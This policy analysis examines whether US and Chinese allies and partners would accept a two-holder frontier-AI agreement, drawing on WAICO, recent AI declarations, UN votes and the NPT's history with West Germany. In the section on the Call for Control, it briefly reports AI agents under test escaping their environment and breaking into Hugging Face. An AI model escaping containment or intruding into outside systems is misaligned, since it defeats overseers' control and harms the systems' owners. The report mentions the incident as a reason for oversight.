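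For **Australia**, accepting China as a privileged holder of frontier AI would mainly strain its alliance with the United States. Australia belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence partnership and plans to buy American nuclear-powered submarines under the AUKUS pact. Both depend on keeping secrets from China, which would be hard to reconcile with giving Chinese officials a right to information about Australian data centres. Canberra banned DeepSeek from government devices in February 2025, but said the reason was the security risk, not the app's nationality. China's trade measures against Australian barley, wine and coal from 2020 also did lasting harm to relations. Even so, the Albanese government's stated policy is to "cooperate where we can, disagree where we must", and it could see an agreement limited to preventing a catastrophe as an area for cooperation.

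**European states** are farther from China and divided over it. Since 2019 the EU has described China as a partner, an economic competitor and a systemic rival. Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek in January 2025, Berlin's reported the app to Apple and Google as unlawful that June, and the Czech government banned it from public administration in July, but no common European ban followed. The strongest objection to China comes from the war in Ukraine. In 2024 NATO leaders called China a "decisive enabler" of Russia's war, and Poland or the Baltic states would have to overlook that to accept Beijing as a guardian of world security. France and Spain have less at stake with China, and their publics see little difference between the two powers on AI. Both countries would probably object mainly to having no vote.

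Distance from China and the seriousness of each country's dispute with it therefore explain much of the likely resistance. All of these governments would welcome Chinese compliance with limits, but most would find it far easier to accept an agreement that bound China than one that also made China a judge of their conduct.

### The invitation to Bletchley

Britain, an American ally, has already invited China into AI governance. Its prime minister, Rishi Sunak, asked China to attend the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, despite objections from members of his own party. His predecessor, Liz Truss, wrote to him urging him to withdraw the invitation. Sunak replied in a speech that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. China sent its vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui.

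The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, along with 26 other countries and the European Union. The signatories included American allies such as Japan, South Korea, Australia, France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands. They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and that they would work together to understand the risks. Signing alongside China did no serious harm to any allied government. American allies can evidently treat China as a necessary participant in work on AI risks, at least when the United States signs too.

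The declaration was easy to sign because it gave China no powers and did not call on anyone to stop anything. Britain was also careful about what else it let China join. The deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, had said beforehand that some sessions might be for like-minded countries only. On the second day a smaller group of governments, including the United States, Japan, South Korea, Australia and several European states but not China, agreed with leading AI companies on testing new models before release. The MIRI draft would give Chinese officials the power to approve training runs in the laboratories of countries that had kept China out of the testing talks.

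## Do China's partners accept China's lead and reject America's?

Many of China's close partners have joined the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body that China launched in 2026. WAICO is the best test of whether China's partners would accept a Chinese privilege in AI and refuse an American one. China is plainly the leading member, but the others have not agreed to leave frontier AI to it, and several buy most of their AI hardware from American companies.

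### From proposal to founding agreement

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025 (China Daily, *China proposes global cooperation body on AI*, 2025). Three days earlier the Trump administration had published a plan to export American AI to its allies. For nearly a year afterwards, no government formally announced that it would join the organisation, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026).

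On 16 July 2026 the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, and representatives of 28 other countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. The founders were 12 Asian countries including China, ten African countries, four Latin American countries, Russia, Belarus and Serbia. No member of the G7 or the EU signed. Another eight governments followed on 30 and 31 July, including Vietnam, Iran, Georgia and Tanzania, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

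By November there were 38 signatories, and China had become the first to ratify (La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*). The Russian government accepted the agreement the same month. The Russian business site Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November as the date both the agreement and the Russian decree took effect. If that date is right, at least one state besides China and Russia must have ratified by then, since the agreement needs three ratifications to take effect.

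### What the members agreed to

WAICO's members undertake to develop AI that is available to all, keep the conditions for developing it open and non-discriminatory, narrow the gap in access, and deal with risks together. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, notes in an article-by-article review that the agreement covers only civilian AI. WAICO's tasks include matching members that need AI products with members that can supply them, coordinating national strategies and technical standards, and supporting open-source software. None of these tasks limits what a member may train, buy or sell, and a member can leave with a year's notice.

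A Council of all members makes decisions, supported by a Secretariat. The Council seeks consensus, but if that fails, it can decide by a two-thirds vote of the members present and voting, provided two-thirds of all members attend. If all 38 signatories ratified and voted, a decision would need 26 votes and any 13 members could block it. China has one vote, like every other member, whereas the MIRI draft would give it a veto.

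Magliveras thinks WAICO might eventually produce legally binding principles without a new treaty, and a two-thirds majority might then try to restrict what members do. But most members joined to get more AI, so they have little reason to vote for limits.

China does have informal advantages in WAICO. It proposed the organisation, hosts its headquarters, holds the treaty documents as depositary and held the first summit in Beijing. It would also be the main supplier of what many members want from WAICO, whereas Austria, which hosts the IAEA without controlling it, does not supply the world's reactors. Donations could add to China's influence. Members pay dues based on the Universal Postal Union's contribution classes, but WAICO may also take funds from companies and other donors if its Council approves and the money does not distort the organisation's aims. Chinese technology companies are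 the obvious candidates.

Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) concludes that China wants to win the support of Global South countries and use it to shape international AI rules. China could succeed even if no WAICO member accepts that China has a right to technology the member must forgo. European analysts at CEIAS, an institute that studies Asia, still consider the effort more aspirational than effective.

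### How close are the founders to China?

The founders include states with very different ties to Beijing. Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries* lists them all. The table covers 12 of them, starting with the five closest to China politically or economically.

| Founder | Main ties to China | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Largest trading partner, and a market for oil under Western sanctions | Its own nuclear arsenal |
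| Belarus | Loans and an industrial park near Minsk | Alliance with Russia |
| Pakistan | About four-fifths of arms imports, and many power plants | Its own nuclear arsenal |
| Laos | About half of foreign public debt, and a railway | Close military ties with Vietnam |
| Cambodia | Loans, roads and the expansion of a naval base | Neutral under its constitution |
| Kazakhstan | Oil and gas pipelines | Alliance with Russia |
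| Brazil | Largest export market | 1947 Rio Treaty with the United States and others |
| Indonesia | Nickel smelters and a high-speed railway | Non-aligned |
| Malaysia | Largest trading partner | Consultation pact with Britain, Australia, New Zealand and Singapore |
| Kenya | Loans for its main railway | "Major non-NATO ally" of the United States since 2024 |
| South Africa | Largest trading partner, and fellow member of BRICS | No alliance with a great power |
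| Oman | Buys most of its oil | Lets American forces use its bases |

China has not promised to defend any of these countries. Its one mutual defence treaty is with North Korea, which was not among WAICO's founders. Brazil is the only member in the table with a treaty that obliges either holder to help defend it, and that holder is the United States.

China's partnerships therefore do not mirror American alliances on security, where the case for tolerating a patron's lead is strongest. Laos, unlike Japan, cannot expect its patron's stronger AI to help defend it. China condemned the American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and the American capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, but it did not intervene in either case. Venezuela and Iran both signed the WAICO agreement in July, and neither government can have expected military protection in return.

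### What China offers instead

China offers technology and training. At the conference that opened the day after the signing, Xi promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years. He also promised AI cooperation centres with groups such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and the "Mazu" weather-warning system for 30 countries, according to Caixin Global (2026). This help is modest. If the 134 developing countries of the Group of 77 shared the training places equally, each would get about 37, or seven or eight a year.

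Chinese models are worth more to most partners than the training. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third on one independent index in August 2026, behind two Claude models, and cost much less to run than the leading American models. It is also "open-weight", meaning that others can download the trained model and run it on their own machines. Washington switched off two Claude models in June, but Beijing could not do the same to a ministry in Nairobi that had already downloaded Kimi K3, although it could stop the release of later versions.

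China has much less to offer in chips than the United States. In June 2025 an American export-control official, Jeffrey Kessler, estimated that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and expected most or all of them to go to Chinese customers. South Korea alone arranged to buy more than that from Nvidia in the same year. Kessler had an interest in showing that the American controls worked, and Chinese output has grown since. Even so, a partner that wants a large data centre soon has to deal with an American supplier, and usually with the American government.

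### Kazakhstan, Malaysia and Brazil

**Kazakhstan** has been one of WAICO's warmest supporters. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev said in Shanghai he appreciated China's leadership in founding the organisation. He offered to host its regional office for Central Asia and proposed a "digital bridge" with China. He also met executives of Chinese technology companies on the day of the signing.

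Kazakhstan's government has meanwhile built its national AI programme on American products. The supercomputer it opened in July 2025 runs on Nvidia chips, and during Tokayev's visit to Washington in November 2025 the government announced a plan to buy up to $2 billion more of them. It also arranged licences for an education version of ChatGPT for about 165,000 teachers. Zhaslan Madiyev, the minister who signed the WAICO agreement for Kazakhstan, heads the ministry responsible for this programme.

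Tokayev's speech suggests why he saw no contradiction. He called for AI governance that covered the whole supply chain, from semiconductors to ethics, and for a move away from zero-sum competition. Kazakhstan lies between Russia and China and has spent three decades cultivating other partners so that neither neighbour dominates it. Its government would object to an exclusive Chinese privilege as much as to an American one, and probably more, because China is next door.

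**Malaysia** has made more concessions to Washington on AI than to Beijing. Its southern state of Johor has become one of Southeast Asia's main data-centre sites, where American and Chinese companies both use facilities that run largely on Nvidia chips. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's advanced AI chips could break American export rules. A week later a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would deploy 3,000 Huawei AI chips by 2026 as part of a national AI system. Her office withdrew the remarks the next day, and the trade ministry said the project was a private venture without government backing.

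The Malaysian government went further in July 2025, when it began to require permits for exporting or re-exporting American AI chips, after pressure from Washington over smuggling to China. In October it signed a trade agreement with the United States, promising to act in line with some American economic-security restrictions. Nine months later, Malaysia founded WAICO with China. It also contests Chinese claims to waters off Borneo, where Chinese coastguard ships have patrolled near its gas fields. If a government like Malaysia's had to choose one holder, its membership of WAICO would not reliably predict which it would choose.

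**Brazil** comes closest to objecting to both powers on principle. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva told the 2025 summit of BRICS, the group of emerging economies that includes China, Russia and India, that AI must not become the privilege of a few countries. The group's statement on AI at that summit called for the United Nations to be at the centre of AI governance. Brazil's own 2024 AI plan provided for about 23 billion reais of spending over four years, including on a supercomputer and models in Portuguese.

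Lula has quarrelled with the Trump administration, which in 2025 imposed heavy tariffs on Brazil and opened an investigation into its treatment of American technology companies, among other matters. Brazilian businesses still rent most of their computing from American cloud providers, while ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has backed a very large data centre in the state of Ceará. Brazil has taken investment from both sides without promising either to give up any of its own projects.

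These three are unrepresentative because they are larger or richer than most WAICO members and can attract offers from both powers. A poor state with heavy debts to China has fewer choices. But even Cambodia, whose government is among the closest to Beijing, did not ask for a Chinese-run order. In Shanghai, Prime Minister Hun Manet said AI should be a bridge and not a geopolitical divide, and asked for wider access to advanced models and computing power.

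### Would they accept a Chinese monopoly?

Nobody has publicly asked WAICO's members whether they would leave frontier AI to China, though they have said a good deal about monopolies in general. An Iranian official at the first summit spoke of preventing a few nations from monopolising the benefits of AI, and another demanded affordable access to models and computing power for every country (Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*). The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security group that includes China, Russia, Pakistan and most of Central Asia, bases its AI cooperation on respect for national sovereignty, according to Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*.

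Such statements deserve some suspicion because many of the speakers were guests at Chinese events and used language that China favours. Their grievances are also mostly with the United States, which leads the controls on advanced chips and has imposed sanctions on Russia, Iran, Cuba and others. China has had less occasion to refuse its partners AI, so their objection to privilege in general has not yet been tested against China.

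The benefits partners get from China are better evidence of how they would respond. They value cheap models, a choice of suppliers and a vote, and a recognised Chinese monopoly would put all three at risk. A company with no competitors could raise its prices or stop publishing its models. A government that happily uses Kimi K3 today is therefore tolerating China's strength under conditions that would end if that strength became exclusive.

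Some governments might still agree. Laos and Cambodia have almost no prospect of training a frontier model, so they would give up very little by forgoing one. If China guaranteed them models and computing power in exchange, they could well sign. But governments like these probably care more about access than about which power provides it, so they would have much the same reason to sign an agreement that also privileged the United States, particularly if it brought them Nvidia chips. Cambodia's government has courted both Xi and Trump, whom it nominated for the Nobel Peace Prize in 2025.

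The MIRI draft would be harder for such partners to accept than a Chinese or American lead alone. Its ban on large training runs would stop the release of better free models. The partners would lose much of what now draws them to China and would have to rely on the two holders to compensate them.

China would also have to reverse its own public position. Xi has said that AI development should be a symphony of international cooperation, not one country's solo, and he presented WAICO as an answer to the Global South's demands. At the same conference, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". In November the Chinese ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join WAICO (UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*). Under the agreement's rules, the United States would have one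 vote, like every other member. Beijing would find it awkward to tell WAICO's members that it had settled the matter with Washington instead.

In the 1960s China denounced the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a device for preserving the superpowers' nuclear monopoly, but in 1992 it joined as one of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states. Its current language on AI is meant to appeal to developing countries, and it could likewise change if the United States offered China equal standing. China's partners are much less certain to accept such an arrangement, because they would still be excluded from it.

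### Russia's separate problem

Russia has more reason than any other WAICO member to refuse a two-holder agreement, because it sees itself as a first-rank power. It is a recognised nuclear-weapon state under the NPT and has a veto in the UN Security Council. An AI agreement with two holders would place it among the states that forgo frontier AI, with the same formal standing as Belarus.

Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and that nobody should have a monopoly on it. In December 2024 he announced plans to develop AI with BRICS partners and others to challenge American dominance (TRT World's *Russia announces AI alliance with BRICS, partners to challenge US dominance* (2024)). Weeks later he told his government and Sberbank, the state-controlled bank that builds some of Russia's main language models, to deepen cooperation with China.

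Russia needs that cooperation, but this does not make it content to be a junior partner. Western sanctions block its legal access to advanced chips, and some Russian companies have built their models on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. Russia might tolerate Chinese superiority as long as it had no alternative, while insisting on its own seat in any formal agreement. It could not soon train a rival to the best American or Chinese systems, but threats of force would have little effect on a state with thousands of nuclear warheads. China would have to choose between supporting Russia's claim to a third seat and asking its most powerful partner to accept a lesser status than it has under the NPT.

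## Do signatures on AI agreements follow the two blocs?

Governments signed four prominent texts on AI between July and November 2026, and the signatures on two of them follow the American and Chinese blocs. The China-led WAICO and the US-led San Francisco Declaration have no founder or signatory in common. The other two texts began in Europe. Partners of both powers signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which Norway and Finland launched in September. France hosted the fourth text, the Paris call on AI safety, in November.

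The table groups governments by what they signed. It counts only WAICO's 29 founders and the Call's first signatories, because more governments have since joined WAICO and the Call is still open for signature.

| Governments | WAICO (16 July) | Call for Control (21 September) | Paris call (9 November) | San Francisco Declaration (15 November) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, South Korea | – | – | – | Signed |
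| Australia, Singapore, United Arab Emirates | – | Signed | – | Signed |
| Kazakhstan, Kenya, South Africa | Signed | Signed | – | – |
| China and 25 others, including Russia, Brazil and Indonesia | Signed | – | – | – |
| Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Netherlands, Norway | – | Signed | Signed | – |
| Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, Spain, Turkey | – | Signed | – | – |
| France | – | Later, in press accounts | Signed | – |

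A signature means something different in each column. WAICO is based on a treaty that states must ratify, while the San Francisco Declaration is a statement of common aims. Individual leaders signed the Call, with foreign ministers signing for Bahrain, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. In Paris, companies and research groups signed alongside governments.

The lack of overlap between San Francisco and WAICO is also less striking because both lists are short. Nine governments signed in San Francisco with the United States, and 28 founded WAICO with China. If the two groups were drawn at random from the other 191 UN members, they would have no members in common about one time in four. The groups were not random, though, since the organisers chose whom to invite.

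The American list may have grown since. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, the official who runs Pax Silica, expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the San Francisco Declaration a week later. If they did, the Netherlands would be the only government on three of the four lists.

Pax Silica as a whole does overlap with WAICO. The National listed Kazakhstan as a member of Pax Silica in June, three weeks before the country helped to found WAICO. Kazakhstan then signed the Call in September. Akorda, the website of Kazakhstan's presidency, reports that President Tokayev wants the country's new digital city to attract technology companies "first of all, from China". Neither Washington nor Beijing has made Kazakhstan choose between the groups.

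### What the Call asks for

The Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched the Call in New York during the UN General Assembly. Støre said they were responding to concerns raised by people at AI companies, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Recent incidents added to the urgency, including one in July in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

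The official text of *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) carries the names of 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. They want mandatory testing of models before release, and they want companies to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, "enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Støre compared this institution to the IAEA.

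Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the Call is not binding and sets no technical thresholds. The Call also does not settle who would vote in the new institution. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* notes that the signatories did not ask for a slowdown in AI development. A government could therefore sign without giving up any of its own AI projects, and the United Arab Emirates, which trains its own models, did so.

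Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, explained signing by saying that the risks of AI cross borders, so safeguards need international cooperation. He also said that supporters should keep looking for ways to involve more countries.

American allies make up most of the list. Eleven of the 20 countries are in NATO, and Australia has its own defence treaty with the United States. Three of the 20, or 15 per cent, are founders of WAICO, almost the same as the share of founders among all UN members other than the United States and China. WAICO's founders were thus about as likely to sign the Call as countries in general. But the three that signed, Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa, all deal extensively with both powers. Russia, Belarus, Pakistan, Laos and Cambodia, which are closer to Beijing, were not among the first signatories.

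France and Austria appear in later press accounts of the Call, but neither was on the original list. Including them would make the group more European without adding any more of China's partners.

### The Paris call

President Emmanuel Macron hosted the Paris call on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. Six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies signed it, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). Five of the six governments had already signed the Call, which the Paris text lists among the efforts it builds on.

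The Paris signatories went into more detail than the Call about testing but did not address a new institution. They committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including the risk that people lose control of them. They agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. They also accepted independent third-party evaluation under the oversight of national authorities. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the companies promised mechanisms for shutting models down. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that the declaration lacks enforcement power, and the signatories did not agree on any shared limit to risk.

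The ten companies include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, three of the most important American firms, although the United States government did not sign the text. Sakana AI of Japan, Synthesia of Britain, Black Forest Labs of Germany and Domyn of Italy also signed, though their governments did not. No Chinese company signed, and neither did Google or Meta.

The Paris list is a weak foundation for a restraint that would have to bind both powers. Bahrain, Finland and Norway have no leading AI developer to regulate. If the signatory companies kept their promises, they would mostly be restricting American laboratories, and Chinese ones would be free to ignore the agreement. American officials who worry about losing their lead to China could cite the list as an example of what they fear.

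### Why neither the United States nor China signed

Neither the Call nor the Paris declaration explains why the United States and China are absent, so their reasons have to come from their other statements.

Washington's reasons are fairly clear. The Trump administration opposes international regulation of AI and voted against a UN scientific panel on AI in February. The Call proposes mandatory testing and a new UN institution, and the administration would probably refuse both. Trump was also preparing to receive Xi that same week and wrote beforehand that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did, however, take part in Macron's meeting.

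China's absence is harder to explain. Chinese officials generally say that AI governance belongs at the United Nations, where the Call would put it. During his visit to Washington, Xi said that both countries had the capability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control, and the Call's signatories want much the same thing. Beijing may have objected to letting independent evaluators examine Chinese models, and may also have preferred its own two-month-old organisation to an initiative by two NATO governments. Or Støre and Stubb may never have seriously sought either power's signature, because negotiating with them would have delayed or weakened the text.

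The two powers did agree with each other that week on a Super Intelligence Dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), an Indian opinion article, contrasts this private arrangement with the middle powers' request for rules that everyone could help to write. It warns that a two-country dialogue about stability could become an effort to set rules for all other countries. The main division over the Call is therefore between the two prospective holders and a group of states that fear being left out of their decisions.

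### Why did Japan, South Korea, India and Britain stay out?

All four of these governments signed the San Francisco Declaration eight weeks after the Call. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed both. Australia is as close an ally of the United States as any of the four, so staying out of the Call doesn't show that a government was trying to please Washington.

**Britain's** prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in the week of the Call that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). A government that hopes to bring the United States and China into one agreement has some reason not to sign a text that neither has signed.

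**India** has argued for years that AI governance must not make the gap between countries that have the technology and those that don't permanent. The Call's signatories tried to meet this concern by asking for stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". The Tribune's article suggests that India still wanted to keep its options open. India is in Pax Silica and not in WAICO, but it had just hosted a summit of BRICS, where China has considerable influence.

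**Japan** and **South Korea** are the hardest to interpret. Both host American troops, and both were trying to protect their access to American chips and markets. Japan had launched the Hiroshima process, a set of voluntary G7 rules for developers of advanced AI, in 2023, and South Korea had hosted the 2024 Seoul summit where leading companies made their Frontier Safety Commitments, so either government might have thought that another declaration added little. Their record at earlier summits suggests that American disapproval alone would not have kept them away.

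### The summits in Paris and New Delhi

In February 2025, France and India chaired an AI summit in Paris that ended with a statement in favour of open, inclusive and ethical AI. That day, 58 countries signed it (The Brussels Times, *Paris Summit*, 2025), including China but not the United States or Britain. Vice-President JD Vance warned in his speech there against heavy regulation of AI and against partnerships with authoritarian governments.

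Many American allies signed the statement, as did China, although the United States refused. The official list, published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), includes Japan, India, Australia and Singapore. South Korea and the United Arab Emirates also signed, so the signatories included six of the ten governments that later met in San Francisco. The list also includes most NATO members and seven countries that later helped found WAICO: Brazil, Cambodia, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Senegal and Serbia.

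A British government spokesperson said the statement did not offer enough practical detail on global governance, according to HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*. China's presence had little to do with Britain's refusal, since Britain had invited China to its own summit in 2023.

India hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026. More than 80 countries endorsed its declaration, including the United States, China and Britain. The text is voluntary and mostly concerns wider access to AI and its use for development. The United States and China could both support it because it called for nothing they weren't already willing to do.

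Fewer countries signed the texts with more specific demands. More than 80 countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration and 58 endorsed the Paris statement, but only 20 initially signed the Call and six governments signed the Paris call. This is partly because dozens of governments attended the two summits, where signing is a courtesy to the host, while the newer texts had less preparation time and are still open for signature. Even so, the decline is so steep that the summit lists are a poor guide to which countries would accept binding rules.

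### How states voted at the United Nations

UN votes have an advantage over signatures because every member receives the same text at the same time. Unlike the other lists, the votes don't depend on who was invited.

The General Assembly's first two resolutions on AI did not divide its members. In March 2024 it adopted an American text on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, which had more than 120 co-sponsors, including China. In July it adopted a Chinese text on helping developing countries build AI capacity, which had more than 140 co-sponsors, including the United States. Both resolutions passed without a vote, so the lists of co-sponsors are the only record of individual countries' positions. The resolutions are not binding, and neither would have restricted any American or Chinese company.

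In February 2026, the UN General Assembly held a recorded vote and approved the appointment of the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by 117 to two, with two abstentions. It had agreed the previous August to create the panel to assess the evidence on AI's risks and benefits. The United States and Paraguay voted against the appointments, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia. An American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

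This vote is evidence that allies do not always follow their patron on AI. The United States asked other countries to help keep the UN out of the subject, and almost none did. But the panel cannot regulate anything, so the allies risked little by voting for it. Another 72 members did not take part in the vote, and some of them may have stayed away to avoid offending Washington. Allies might behave quite differently if the UN were choosing inspectors instead of scientists.

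The panel has since become a source of support for the Call. On the day of the launch, it published a brief on AI safety and the loss of human control that described existing safeguards as "unravelling". UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the brief and the Call in the same statement, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).

### Is there a third group that wants rules for both powers?

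Signatures on these texts show which other governments a state is willing to join on AI and what kind of rules it is willing to ask for in public. They do not show that a state accepts any country as a privileged holder of frontier AI, because none of the texts recognises a holder. A state that does not sign is not necessarily an opponent of whoever organised the text.

The Call is informative on that narrower point. Twenty governments, 12 of them American treaty allies, asked for mandatory testing of frontier models without the agreement of the United States or China, whose companies the testing would chiefly affect. Canada and Germany could have kept quiet to protect their relations with Washington, and Kenya could have limited itself to WAICO, where nobody was asking China to submit to tests.

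This is somewhat encouraging for supporters of a two-holder agreement. The signatories want verification and capability thresholds, which any serious agreement on frontier AI would need. They would probably sympathize with much of the MIRI draft's purpose, but they would object to its two-member Council because they want a body in which other states take part.

It is much less certain that the signatories would hold out for a seat. None has said that it would reject a US-Chinese agreement that gave it no vote. Most depend on American chips and cloud services, and the Call has no means of putting pressure on either power. The EU has some leverage because it already requires developers who sell the most capable models in Europe to assess and reduce serious risks. Kenya and Moldova have no comparable leverage.

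Most of the governments that made the demand also had little to lose from it. Few of them host a company near the frontier, so they were mainly asking for rules on other countries' firms. A limit on training runs would affect them more directly. Germany, Spain and the Netherlands, for example, have not offered to give up the EU's planned gigafactories.

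## How did the nuclear treaty win over allies of both superpowers?

In the late 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union asked their allies for something close to what an AI agreement with two privileged holders would require of states now. An ally that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and recognised both superpowers' arsenals, including the one aimed at it.

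West Germany was the hardest case. Soviet troops were based in East Germany, and West German industry could build a bomb. In 1966 American intelligence estimated that West Germany could produce enough fissile material for a weapon within two years, according to the National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents. The treaty would also let its allies Britain and France keep their nuclear weapons. West Germany nonetheless signed in November 1969 and ratified in May 1975, after a dispute that nearly broke up its government.

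### What West Germany had already given up

In 1954 Chancellor Konrad Adenauer promised that West Germany would not produce nuclear weapons on its own soil. The Western allies had made this a condition of letting the country rearm and join NATO. Schrafstetter (2024) points out in *The Long Shadow of the Past* that the promise still left Bonn free to acquire weapons from someone else or to help make them abroad.

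Adenauer and his successors had several reasons to keep that option. They hoped the possibility of a German bomb would make Moscow more willing to negotiate over reunification. They wanted equal standing with Britain and France. They also expected any war between the superpowers to take place largely on German territory, and wanted some say in how NATO would fight it.

For some years the United States offered a compromise called the Multilateral Force, a fleet of nuclear-armed ships with crews from several NATO countries. It would have given West Germany a limited share in the control of nuclear weapons. The Soviet government refused to sign any non-proliferation treaty while the plan was under consideration, and Britain and France disliked it too. At the end of 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's administration decided to let the plan lapse gradually.

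In the autumn of 1966, American negotiators accepted treaty wording that ruled out any such sharing. Secretary of State Dean Rusk showed it to the Soviets before the allies because he saw no point in alarming the allies until he knew that Moscow was serious. The Germans therefore lost the fleet, and they learned of the new text only after the Soviets, their main enemy, had seen it.

### The objections of 1967

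Kurt Georg Kiesinger became West German chancellor in December 1966, leading a "grand coalition" of his Christian Democrats (CDU), their Bavarian sister party (CSU) and the Social Democrats (SPD). On 27 February 1967 he told party journalists that the superpowers were engaged in "atomic complicity" over the heads of their allies, and he accused Washington of giving his government too little information, according to The Press' news report *Nuclear Treaty* (1967). In March he told the American disarmament chief, William Foster, that he feared an "erosion" of relations and would have liked to discuss the subject in private first, according to US Embassy Bonn's *Ambassador Foster's Meeting with Chancellor Kiesinger* (1967).

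Others on the right went further. Adenauer, by then 91 and out of office, called the treaty a "Morgenthau-Plan squared", after a 1944 American proposal to strip Germany of its heavy industry. Franz Josef Strauß, the finance minister and leader of the CSU, called it a "Versailles of cosmic dimension". He warned the chancellor privately that the treaty would make Germany the object of a "super-cartel of the world powers", and promised to fight it in public if the cabinet agreed to sign (*Letter, Minister Franz J. Strauß to Chancellor Kurt G. Kiesinger*, 1967).

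More specific complaints lay behind this language. German industry feared that foreign inspectors would steal its secrets and hold back its civil nuclear programme. Ministers disliked the treaty's long duration and wanted to keep open the possibility that a united Europe might one day have its own deterrent. *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany* (Malin, 1967), a background paper for Johnson's visit to Bonn that April, reported that German officials were also reluctant, though they rarely said so openly, to give up access to atomic weapons permanently without any progress on reunification.

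German leaders worried much more about what Moscow could do with the treaty than about the legality of the Soviet arsenal, which would exist whatever Bonn signed. Strauß passed on a paper arguing that the Soviets might use the treaty's vague wording to push Germany towards neutrality, or might later claim that American weapons on German soil broke it. Moscow also claimed a right to intervene in West Germany under clauses of the UN Charter about former enemy states. In a Foreign Office telegram, *Staatssekretär Duckwitz an die Botschaft in Washington*, Duckwitz (1969) reports Kiesinger's complaint that the Soviets treated his country as a pariah under these clauses while demanding its signature.

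The Soviets did little to calm such fears. Premier Alexei Kosygin said that West Germany should sign "whether she wants this or not", according to the US Department of State's *Kosygin's Remarks on Non-Proliferation in London* (1967).

Kiesinger was less hostile to the treaty than his February speech suggests. In April he told the American vice-president, Hubert Humphrey, that the treaty was a "serious problem" but that he disagreed with the conservatives who thought it politically unacceptable (US Embassy Bonn's *Vice President's Visit III* (1967)). Washington still had to work out what would win over the rest of his party.

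### Reassurance from Washington

The first way to win over NATO allies was to include them in planning for nuclear war. In December 1966 NATO created the Nuclear Planning Group, in which West Germany had a permanent place alongside the United States, Britain and Italy, while other members took turns. German ministers received information about American weapons and plans and helped write guidelines for their use, but they gained no control over any warhead. The group was a modest substitute for the Multilateral Force, but the Soviets could accept it because consultation transferred no weapons.

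Washington then had to show that the treaty would leave these arrangements alone. Articles I and II bar the transfer not only of nuclear weapons but also of control over them, which could have been read as a ban on much of what NATO did. In April 1967 the State Department set out its own reading:

- The treaty covers only what it prohibits, and it prohibits the transfer of bombs and warheads. Aircraft and missiles that could carry them fall outside it.
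- Allies may consult and plan together on nuclear defence, as long as nobody transfers weapons or control.
- The United States may station its warheads on allied territory under its own control. If the allies decided to go to war, the treaty would no longer be controlling.
- A future European federation that controlled its own defence and foreign policy could inherit the nuclear status of a member such as France.

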